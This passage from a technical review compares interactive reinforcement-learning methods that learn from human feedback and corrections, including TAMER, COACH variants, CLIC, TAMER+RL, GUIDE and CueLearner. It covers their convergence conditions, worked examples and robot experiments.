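Human teachers can meet these conditions only approximately. They can't see the probabilities in the agent's policy and have to estimate them by watching. They also have to convey the size of each advantage, including long-term consequences, but a single press of "good" or "bad" gives only the sign. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* lists Convergent COACH among the methods that rest on a proof and TAMER among those supported mainly by experiments, but the proof for Convergent COACH assumes an idealised teacher.

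### Testing Convergent COACH against TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues first compared TAMER and Convergent COACH in a simulated grid world with three types of feedback. TAMER did slightly better than Convergent COACH when the simulated teacher rewarded every action that matched the best policy. When the feedback was the true advantage, Convergent COACH did best, and 29% of the TAMER runs failed to improve in 100 episodes.

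The second result is weak evidence against TAMER because the version tested was simplified. It added a fraction of each signal to the prediction, instead of a fraction of the prediction error, so repeated praise raises the prediction indefinitely.

#### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The researchers also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer used a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4.

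The program handled late feedback by applying each signal to what the robot had done about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. For +1 and −1, the weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. For +4, the weight took almost four minutes to halve, so the trainer could use that button to reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

Convergent COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. Three of them were simple reactions to a pink ball, such as following it or backing away when it was near, and TAMER learned these too. It failed at the two behaviours that the trainer built up from parts:

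- **Moving back and forth between the ball and a cylinder:** The trainer taught the robot how to respond to each object separately. With TAMER, the robot forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder.
- **Going to the cylinder:** The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. TAMER spread each signal over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, so it couldn't credit the whole approach.

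The second failure has little to do with policy-dependent feedback. It shows the limits of a short credit window.

#### When praise lowers a prediction

In a further test, praise made a TAMER robot stop behaving correctly. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer used a rapid burst of rewards, which the program added together, to teach it to stay, and then taught it to move forward when the cylinder was alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward.

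Suppose the reward model predicted 3 for staying and 2.5 for moving forward. A single reward of +1 is less than the predicted 3, so with a step size of 0.3 the prediction for staying falls to 3 + 0.3 × (1 − 3) = 2.4, which is below the prediction for moving. In Convergent COACH, by contrast, any positive signal, however small, makes the action more likely.

This failure depends on rewards of different sizes. A designer who uses TAMER can avoid most of the problem by recording every signal as +1 or −1 and not adding up rapid presses. The prediction for a well-trained action then stays near +1, and praise can hardly lower it. Problems will still occur if a teacher later punishes an action they once praised.

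The trainer in all the TurtleBot tests was one of the researchers and deliberately used the teaching strategies that Convergent COACH supports. The tests show that the method works on a fast-acting robot with a skilled trainer, but not whether a non-expert would do better with it than with TAMER.

The robot's image features were designed by hand, which a neural network can make unnecessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends Convergent COACH to deep neural networks and also treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage. CANOR COACH builds on this version.

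### A missing discount factor

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found a weakness in Convergent COACH. They considered three kinds of feedback that a teacher might give:

- **Reward feedback:** the immediate task reward for the action.
- **Policy feedback:** 1 if the action is the one the teacher would have chosen, and 0 otherwise.
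- **Advantage feedback:** how much better the action is than the agent's current policy.

The paper's abstract states that Convergent COACH can behave suboptimally under all three. This happens because its updates ignore the discount factor γ, so the agent weighs later rewards as heavily as immediate ones. In the paper's example, going left earns 4 points immediately and 10 a step later, while going right earns 10 immediately. The discounted return is 4 + 10γ for left and 10 for right, so left is better only if γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5, right is better by 10 to 9, but an agent that ignores γ compares 14 with 10 and goes left.

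That example uses reward feedback, and Shah and colleagues argue that policy feedback leads to the same problem. For advantage feedback, they contradict their abstract in the body of the paper, where they accept MacGlashan and colleagues' argument that the original method should converge. How much the weakness matters in practice is also debatable, since few teachers have a discount factor in mind and many would be happy with the 14 points.

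#### The episodic version

Shah and colleagues propose a variant called E-COACH, for episodic COACH, which counts the steps t since the start of the episode and uses the update

change in θ = α × γᵗ × f × e

where e is the sum of ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a) over all the steps so far. Each signal therefore affects every earlier action in the episode, and signals count for less the later they arrive. The researchers prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. For advantage feedback, the proof relies on the fact that the advantages of later actions average out to zero, so crediting them to earlier actions does no harm on average.

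The discount can shrink later signals too much. With γ = 0.9, a signal at step 50 counts for only 0.5% as much as one at the start. The TurtleBot would reach step 50 in less than two seconds, so a designer would have to set γ very close to 1.

The proof for policy feedback also assumes that the agent can keep collecting rewards of 1 forever. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the problem of reward cycles can return. With γ = 0.9, an agent one step from the goal gets 1 for finishing, but a discounted total of about 4.7 if it keeps stepping away and back.

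In a simulated 10-by-10 grid world, E-COACH performed well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did poorly with reward feedback, as expected of a myopic agent, and also had difficulty with advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues left the original Convergent COACH out of this comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the change helps. They acknowledge that people don't typically give reward feedback, the case where their correction is clearest.

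### How a correction goes out of date

The corrective COACH and its successors have a different version of the problem. In D-COACH, the exact targets stored in the replay buffer become outdated as the policy improves.

Suppose the best steering value is 0.8, the agent steers at 0.3, and the error magnitude e is 0.1. The teacher presses "increase", and the program stores a target of 0.4. After more corrections, the agent steers at 0.7. The teacher's first correction meant "more than 0.3", which is still good advice, and the agent now follows it. But whenever the program draws the old target from the buffer, it trains the network towards 0.4, away from the best value.

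Old targets also slow the agent's learning. In the simplified case where the network always settles on the average of the stored targets, the teacher would need 83 presses to move the action from 0.3 to 0.8, compared with five if each press moved it by the full 0.1.

D-COACH limits the harm from outdated corrections by keeping only recent ones in its buffer. López Bosque (2021) explains in *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* that a large buffer contains outdated targets, but a small one makes the network overfit to recent situations and forget what it learned earlier. This restricts D-COACH to tasks that don't require much data.

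López Bosque's alternative, Batch Deep COACH (BD-COACH), stores the state, the action and the direction of the correction instead of a fixed target. A second neural network learns from these records to predict how the teacher would correct any action in any state. When the program revisits the old state in the example, the policy now steers at 0.7. The second network predicts that the teacher would still say "increase", so the program sets a new target of 0.8. This target reflects the current policy, but it can be wrong early in training, when the network's predictions are unreliable.

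### CLIC: a correction as a set of acceptable actions

CLIC, the method from *From Action Labels to Sets*, replaces these exact targets with sets of acceptable actions. The simplest way to define a set is the half-space rule. If the agent took action aʳ and the correction points to aʰ, the acceptable actions are all those at least as close to aʰ as to aʳ:

distance(a, aʳ) ≥ distance(a, aʰ)

In the steering example, aʳ is 0.3 and aʰ is 0.4, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 0.35, and every value from there upwards is acceptable. This includes both 0.7 and 0.8, so the old correction no longer conflicts with the improved policy.

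Later corrections narrow the range. If the teacher presses "increase" at 0.7, the new target is 0.8 and the acceptable values start at 0.75. If the agent then overshoots to 0.9 and the teacher presses "decrease", the acceptable values end at 0.85. The intersection of the three sets is the range from 0.75 to 0.85, which contains the best value.

The rule can exclude the best action during fine-tuning. If the agent steers at 0.78 and the teacher presses "increase", aʰ is 0.88 and the boundary is 0.83, which rules out 0.8. A smaller e reduces the risk, and CLIC also has a setting that moves the boundary closer to the agent's action.

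The sets remain valid when the agent changes, but not when the teacher's preference changes. If the teacher decides that 0.5 would be better, the old corrections still limit the value to at least 0.75, so no value satisfies both the old and new corrections.

#### From half-spaces to a cone

When the agent has several controls, a half-space is too vague because it can include about half of all possible actions, many of which have little to do with the advised direction. The CLIC-Half version therefore intersects many half-spaces to form a rough cone that opens in the direction of the correction. A narrow cone is more informative, but it can exclude the best action if the correction points slightly the wrong way. In one simulated task, accurate corrections became less useful when the cone's angle exceeded 120°. When corrections were 45° off, success fell if the angle was below 90°.

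#### Training without hard boundaries

CLIC-Half trains its policy without computing the intersection for every state. The policy is an energy-based model, a neural network that assigns a number to each action in a given state. The lower the number, the more likely the action. The program scores sample actions by how well they fit a stored correction, multiplies each score by the action's current probability, and trains the policy towards the result.

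For a half-space, the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−x/T)), where x = distance(a, aʳ) − distance(a, aʰ)

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, and T sets how sharp the boundary is. With T = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the correction from 0.3 to 0.4 gives every steering value of 0.4 or more a score of 0.73, and every value of 0.3 or less a score of 0.27. Since 0.7 and 0.8 get the same score, the old correction doesn't favour either.

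#### Convergence conditions

*From Action Labels to Sets* includes a proof that the intersection eventually contains only optimal actions, provided that:

- The policy always has some chance of choosing an action in the current intersection.
- The teacher has some chance of correcting any suboptimal action the agent takes.
- The set for each correction includes at least one optimal action.

The proof applies to a single fixed state in which the optimal actions form one connected region. This excludes a state where the agent could pass a box equally well on either side. The proof also requires a stronger version of the first condition, in which the agent has some chance of trying the bad actions that remain in the intersection. Otherwise the teacher cannot rule them out.

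In a continuous task, the teacher is unlikely to correct exactly the same state twice. CLIC therefore depends on the network generalizing from corrected states to similar ones, and the proof doesn't cover that generalization.

### CLIC and D-COACH in simulation

The researchers compared the methods on four simulated robot tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, placing a square nut on a peg, moving a can to a bin, and lifting an object with two arms. The teacher was a scripted expert policy that gave an accurate direction every second time step if the agent's action was far enough from the expert's. Each method trained for 160 episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment three times.

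| Success rate | CLIC-Half | CLIC-Explicit | D-COACH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing the T | 0.853 | 0.733 | 0.520 |
| Placing the nut | 0.940 | 0.065 | 0.243 |
| Moving the can | 0.983 | 0.890 | 0.693 |
| Lifting with two arms | 0.955 | 0.920 | 0.115 |
| Average | 0.933 | 0.652 | 0.393 |

The researchers tested BD-COACH, a version of D-COACH they had refined to improve its performance. It updates its old targets, so outdated targets in the buffer can't alone explain the gap.

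Part of the gap comes from the type of policy. CLIC-Half can represent several good actions for the same state, while D-COACH outputs only one. CLIC-Explicit also outputs a single action, so it is a fairer test of whether sets work better than targets. It clearly beat D-COACH on three tasks but did worse at placing the nut, a task with more than one good solution. A training step takes about 13 milliseconds with CLIC-Explicit and 201 with CLIC-Half.

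Another comparison shows that treating corrections as exact targets can mislead an agent. Diffusion Policy, which imitates the actions it is given, succeeded 96% of the time when the teacher supplied the correct actions. Its success rate fell to 1.5% when the teacher supplied relative corrections, which were only small improvements on what the agent was doing at the time.

The simulated teacher's correction rule suited CLIC. The teacher corrected the agent only when their actions differed by more than 0.2, and each correction pointed to an action 0.2 away from the agent's, so the half-space boundary could never exclude the teacher's action. A person making fine adjustments wouldn't reliably stop correcting once the difference fell to 0.2.

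### CLIC on real robots

Human teachers also used CLIC to train a robot arm on three tasks, but the researchers didn't test D-COACH on any of them.

- **Catching a ball on a string:** The teacher gave relative corrections to either the arm's movement or the gripper. After training, CLIC-Explicit always caught the ball within two attempts, and on the first attempt 40% of the time. Training took 74 minutes, not counting resets and evaluations.
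- **Pouring marbles from a bottle into a bowl:** The teacher began by taking control and showing the arm the right movements, then switched to relative corrections for fine adjustments from the 16th episode. The success rate of CLIC-Explicit rose from 60% at episode 26 to 90% at episode 41.
- **Pushing a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one:** The teacher demonstrated the right actions instead of giving relative corrections. In the hardest starting positions, CLIC-Half succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 30% for Diffusion Policy and 10% for another imitation method.

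The ball-catching task is the best evidence that relative corrections work with CLIC on a real robot, because the ball moves too fast for a person to demonstrate the catch easily. The pouring task is weaker evidence, because the teacher had already shown the arm much of what to do before giving the first relative correction.

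## Adding a task reward and continuing without the teacher

An agent that learns only from a teacher stops improving when the teacher leaves or can no longer see what to change. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describes a "human bottleneck" in robot training: human supervisors get tired, react late and cost money, which limits how long training can last. A designer can get past these limits by adding a task reward, training a model to stand in for the teacher, or both.

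Someone has to define the task reward and find a way to measure it, which is work that TAMER and COACH were meant to avoid. The designer also has to decide whether the task reward or the teacher's feedback takes priority when they conflict. Suppose a teacher wants a robot to drive gently, but the task reward counts only the time to the goal. The robot ends up driving fast if the teacher's influence fades during training. Keeping that influence may make the robot drive gently, but it will also preserve the teacher's mistakes.

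### Combining TAMER with a task reward

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, see human reward and task reward as complementary. Human reward gives the agent much more information but contains mistakes, whereas task reward is correct by definition. In their combined method, TAMER+RL, the task reward alone defines the best behaviour, and human reward helps the agent find it sooner.

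In the first version, a person trains a TAMER agent and leaves. A reinforcement learning agent then learns Q, the predicted return, from the task reward, with help from the finished reward model Ĥ. Four of the eight combinations they tried were largely successful. In the formulas, β is the strength of the teacher's influence:

| Technique | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | Learn from r + βĤ(s,a) instead of the task reward r |
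| Q augmentation | Use Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) both to choose actions and to update Q |
| Action biasing | Choose the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a), but update Q from the task reward alone |
| Control sharing | Take the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a) with probability β, and otherwise choose as usual |

#### Why the teacher's influence should fade

For every technique in the table except Q augmentation, the program multiplied β by 0.98 after each episode, so the teacher's influence halved about every 34 episodes. The task reward can therefore eventually outweigh the teacher's influence. Suppose Q is −90 for pushing left and −88 for pushing right, so right is better, but Ĥ wrongly predicts 0.8 for left and −0.4 for right. Under action biasing with β = 10, the totals are −82 and −92, and the agent goes left. After 89 episodes β has fallen below 1.67 and the agent goes right, whereas with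 β fixed at 10 it would keep going left.

With reward shaping, a constant β can change which behavior earns the most reward. Each step in Mountain Car gives a reward of −1. If the model learned from a generous teacher predicts 0.5 for most pushes and β is 4, those steps earn −1 + 4 × 0.5 = +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the top. If β fades instead, the reward for these steps is negative again after 35 episodes.

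Fading out the teacher's influence removes their preferences as well as their mistakes. It suits a teacher who knows a faster way to reach a goal that the task reward already describes, but not one who wants something the reward leaves out.

#### What worked

For the 2010 experiment, Knox and Stone took reward models from two of their original nineteen Mountain Car teachers, one typical and one the best. They ran each combination for 500 episodes, at least 30 times. Action biasing earned the most total reward, followed by control sharing. With the typical teacher's model, both beat the TAMER agent and Sarsa(λ) alone. Even with 1,000 episodes, Sarsa(λ) mostly didn't match their final performance. Adding Ĥ to the agent's list of features made it worse than Sarsa(λ) alone.

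Three of the four successful techniques used a fading β, and none of the other four did. This result is consistent with the argument for fading but isn't a test of it, because the techniques also differed in what they changed, and Q augmentation succeeded with a constant β.

The starting values of Q mattered too. Sarsa(λ) alone did best with Q starting at 0, which is optimistic when every step has a reward of −1. An action's value then falls when the agent tries it, so the actions the teacher recommends soon have lower values than untried ones. Starting Q at about −120 largely avoided this problem.

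In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) retested the four successful techniques and added a cart-pole task. Action biasing and control sharing beat both TAMER alone and Sarsa(λ) alone in both tasks. Reward shaping, which other researchers most often recommended, made no significant difference on the cart-pole task, even at the best β tested. Overall, techniques did better the more directly they influenced action choice, and worse the more they interfered with Q updates. An agent that gets help only with choosing actions can still learn accurate values from what happens next. DQN-TAMER later used action biasing with neural networks.

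#### Letting the teacher step in at any time

In the same paper, Knox and Stone let the teacher train the agent while it was also learning from the task reward. A fixed fading schedule doesn't work here, because the teacher may come back. The program instead keeps a number e between 0 and 1 for each feature. The number rises when the teacher trains the agent while that feature is active, and decays when there is no training. In a state with features f₁, f₂ and so on, the influence is

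β = c × (e₁f₁ + e₂f₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where c is a constant. If e₁ is 0.9 and e₂ is 0.1, then β is 0.74c in a state with the features (0.8, 0.2) and only 0.26c in a state with the features (0.2, 0.8). Recent teaching therefore has most effect in situations like the ones the teacher has just covered.

One of the researchers trained the agents three times per condition. Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed Sarsa(λ). In the condition with the smallest gain, on the cart-pole, the agent still earned almost twice as much reward as Sarsa(λ). Teaching helped most at the start, but agents that had first learned alone for 20 or 25 episodes also benefited, and in three of four comparisons they then did better than agents taught from scratch. Three runs per condition with an expert teacher are too few to estimate how much a non-expert would gain.

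### Guiding policy search with corrections

Policy search usually makes random changes to the policy's weights, runs an episode with each version, and moves towards the versions that scored well. Celemin's group combined policy search with COACH in two ways. In the sequential version, a teacher corrects the agent until they can't improve it further, and policy search then refines the resulting policy.

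In the simultaneous version, the teacher's corrections replace the random changes. Each attempt starts with the weights the previous one ended with, because teachers could think the agent was rejecting their advice if the program went back to random variations between attempts. When a teacher makes no corrections during an attempt, the random changes return. After ten attempts, the program averages the ten versions, giving more weight to those that scored better on the task.

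This average can undo a mistake. Suppose the policy has a single weight, the force of a push, and the teacher's corrections over three attempts produce 1.4 newtons, then 1.8, and then, by mistake, 1.0. The program rescales the costs so that the best attempt has 0 and the worst has 1, and gives each force a share of the average proportional to e^(−cost/λ), where λ is a setting. If the rescaled costs are 0.5, 0 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the shares are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. The new force is therefore 1.63 newtons, whereas COACH alone would have continued from 1.0.

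The group tested this on the cart-pole task with a simulated teacher whose corrections were wrong 0, 20 or 40% of the time. COACH alone improved fastest at first but was most affected by the errors. The simultaneous version overtook COACH after about 30, 40 and 90 episodes at the three error rates. With 0 or 20% errors, the simultaneous version ended up better than the policy used as the teacher.

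Five people then taught agents in the same task and on the real motorised pendulum. On the cart-pole, learning with human corrections was about five times as fast as policy search alone. On the pendulum, policy search needed seven times as many episodes to match the performance people achieved with COACH in 20. The combined versions reached the best final performance in both tasks. They also reduced the error of a real three-joint arm by 40% compared with COACH alone, to an average of 7 mm. People find it hard to judge depth by eye, whereas the task reward used the measured distance.

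#### Arms with up to 50 joints

Celemin and colleagues later applied the simultaneous version to fast arm movements. A simulated arm had to pass through a given point 0.3 seconds after it started moving. Five people, three of them without a technical background, corrected the position of its hand. The table shows how many attempts it took to reduce the initial cost by 95%:

| Joints | With corrections | Policy search alone |
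| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50 | 210 |
| 10 | 30 | About 11 times as many |
| 50 | 25 | Not reached in 500 |

Corrections helped most with the 50-joint arm, because its many joints gave it many ways to move its hand slightly to the left. The two-joint arm sometimes couldn't make such a move, or had to jump to a very different pose to make it, so a correct instruction could produce a bad change. With the two-joint arm, policy search alone overtook the combined method after 280 attempts and finished with a cost reduction of 99.2%, compared with 97.9% for the combined method.

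#### Catching a ball in a cup

The researchers also taught a real seven-joint arm to swing a ball on a string and catch it in a cup. One teacher was an author of the paper and the other had no technical experience. Starting from a human demonstration, policy search alone first produced successful catches after about 60 attempts, COACH after 10 and the combined method after 15. COACH stopped improving soon afterwards, because people saw little reason to correct a robot that was catching the ball. The combined method kept improving until about the 70th attempt and had the best average result. Without a demonstration, policy search needed about 170 attempts, while COACH and the combined method each needed only about five more than they did with one.

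With a smaller cup, COACH alone performed nearly as well as the combined method. An off-centre ball hit the rim, so the teachers could see the remaining errors and kept correcting for longer. How much a teacher can improve an agent therefore depends partly on whether they can see its errors.

The original task reward was for bringing the ball down close to the centre of the cup. The robot received no reward until the ball rose above the rim, so the researchers had to add a reward for height. They used a motion-tracking system to measure the positions of the ball and the cup.

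#### Corrections in deep reinforcement learning

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration* (Scholten, Wout and colleagues, 2019) adds corrections to DDPG, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm. When the agent explores, the method combines the policy and the feedback based on the uncertainty of each. In experiments with both human and simulated teachers, this sped up learning, improved final performance and made the agent more robust to wrong feedback.

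*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) gives the teacher an even narrower role. The teacher's corrections determine when a robot explores and in which directions, but the task reward determines the correction it finally learns. The robot can therefore still learn the right amount if the teacher pushes too far in a useful direction. However, it explores only the directions it found in the teacher's corrections, so the task reward is less likely to help if the teacher never corrects in the direction that matters.

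### Training a model to replace the teacher

After the teacher leaves, GUIDE continues training with a model that imitates the teacher's ratings. For the first 10 minutes, Zhang and colleagues add the teacher's current rating to the task reward, and DDPG learns from the sum with a discount factor of 0.99. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to predict the rating for each state and action. For the next 10 minutes, its predictions replace the teacher's ratings.

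The human part of this sum is never phased out. In the treasure-hunting game, the agent gets +10 for the treasure and −1 for each step, while ratings range from −1 to 1. A teacher who gives +1 whenever the agent explores cancels the step penalty, and the network can keep cancelling it after the teacher leaves.

The method still worked well for the 50 untrained adults in the study. In the treasure hunt and the hide-and-seek game, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG with the task reward alone, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the time. In bowling, GUIDE had only a slight advantage. Since both agents used DDPG, the ratings are the most likely cause of the difference.

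There is less evidence that the network is a good substitute for a person. The researchers looked at its predictions for new episodes and found them useful, but the agent's later progress could also have come from the task reward. The network also reproduces its teacher's weaknesses. Before teaching, each person took six short tests of skills such as reaction speed and mentally rotating shapes, and those who scored higher tended to train better agents.

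#### From ratings to comparisons

Ji and Chen reused the ratings from the GUIDE study to train better substitutes for the teachers. They found that teachers often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times, which fits the idea that people's standards shift as the agent improves.

The first version of their method, Pref-GUIDE Individual, takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, and compares all 45 possible pairs. A difference of less than 5% of the rating scale counts as a tie. Suppose a teacher rates three pieces of behaviour 0.80, 0.75 and 0.50 early in training, then becomes stricter and rates three similar pieces 0.20, 0.15 and −0.10. Although the ratings conflict, both sets produce the same comparisons, with the first two pieces tied and both better than the third.

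A reward model R then learns from the comparisons. It treats the probability that the teacher prefers behaviour A to behaviour B as

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If R(A) is 1 and R(B) is 0, this probability is 73%. Training adjusts R so that the probabilities fit the comparisons.

The second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the reward models of all 50 people. Each model votes on every pair, and a tie counts as half a vote for each side. If 35 models vote for A, 10 vote for B and 5 tie, the pair gets the label (35 + 2.5) / 50 = 0.75. A final reward model learns from these labels, which preserve the degree of disagreement.

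After the human phase, the agents trained with the learned rewards for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in each of the other games. With the 15 teachers who had the best test scores, Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE in all three games. With all 50, it fell slightly below GUIDE in the treasure hunt, so comparisons alone don't make up for poor feedback. Voting did best with both groups, and in the two harder games it also beat a detailed reward that experts had designed. Training a single model on everyone's comparisons worked better than voting in bowling but worse in the harder games.

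Voting requires a lot of teaching. Fifty people teaching for 10 minutes each spend more than eight hours on one game. Voting also removes only the mistakes that people don't share.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests a method that learns how far to trust each of several simulated experts. An expert who was systematically wrong was more useful than one who answered at random, and more feedback didn't make up for bad feedback. Methods without these trust estimates learned a distorted reward from hostile experts even when the task itself gave frequent rewards. Bad feedback can therefore still mislead an agent that has a task reward if the agent keeps learning from both.

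### CueLearner: a model that gives corrections

Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, train a model to replace a teacher who gives corrective advice, which they call relative feedback. For each state and action, a neural network φ learns to predict the advised direction multiplied by a fixed step size. The program then corrects the agent's action repeatedly:

new action = action + φ(state, action)

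Suppose the agent first chooses to hit a billiard ball at 30°, and the best angle is 42°. If the network predicts changes of +5°, +5°, +2° and then 0°, the angle moves to 35°, 40° and 42° and stays there. The program stops when the changes become very small or after a maximum number of rounds.

#### Guiding exploration

The teacher first labels random actions to guide exploration. The agent then learns from the task reward, while the network corrects its actions in every second episode for a set number of episodes. A mistaken correction can waste some of these episodes, but it doesn't change the reward, and the agent eventually explores without guidance. The agent can therefore use the task reward to correct mistakes, just as fading allows in TAMER+RL.

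The researchers used simulated teachers to compare corrections with other signals. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training steps needed by about a third, and approval or disapproval required five times as many labels for the same gain. In a second task, where a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal without collisions, reinforcement learning alone was ineffective, but 350 to 500 corrections were enough to guide it. Approval and disapproval took almost ten times as many labels, while demonstrations took only 50 to 100.

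This is good evidence that a correction carries more information than a judgement, because the learning algorithm stayed the same. But the size of the gap depends on how rarely the simulated teacher approved. In billiards it approved only of shots within 5° of the right direction. About 3% of random shots would meet that limit, so nearly every judgement would be a "no". The researchers chose this limit because it worked best for the method.

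The researchers also gave 500 corrections themselves, in less than 40 minutes, by marking each of the simulated robot's movements as correct or as needing to turn clockwise or anticlockwise. The resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with few collisions. Nobody outside the research team taught an agent, so the time a non-expert would need is unknown.

#### Adapting a finished policy

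The same kind of model can correct an agent after training, without changing its policy. When the researchers rotated the robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 corrections raised it to 82%. In another test, corrections taught the robot to pass obstacles on a preferred side 96% of the time, without reducing its success rate. *ORPA* (2026) describes a related method for robot arms, in which a person says "too left" or "too high" after a failed attempt and a network computes a correction that suits the situation.

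In this use of CueLearner, there is no task reward to check the corrections, so the model keeps repeating the teacher's mistakes. Limiting how far it can change each action reduces the damage, but also restricts what it can fix. After the robot moved to a very different building, its original policy succeeded 68% of the time. With learned corrections of up to 60°, the success rate was 65%. With corrections of up to 180°, it fell to 61%, and collisions rose from 4% to 21%. When a route-planning program supplied the right corrections under the wider limit, the success rate reached 93%, so the robot needed large changes that the model had failed to learn.
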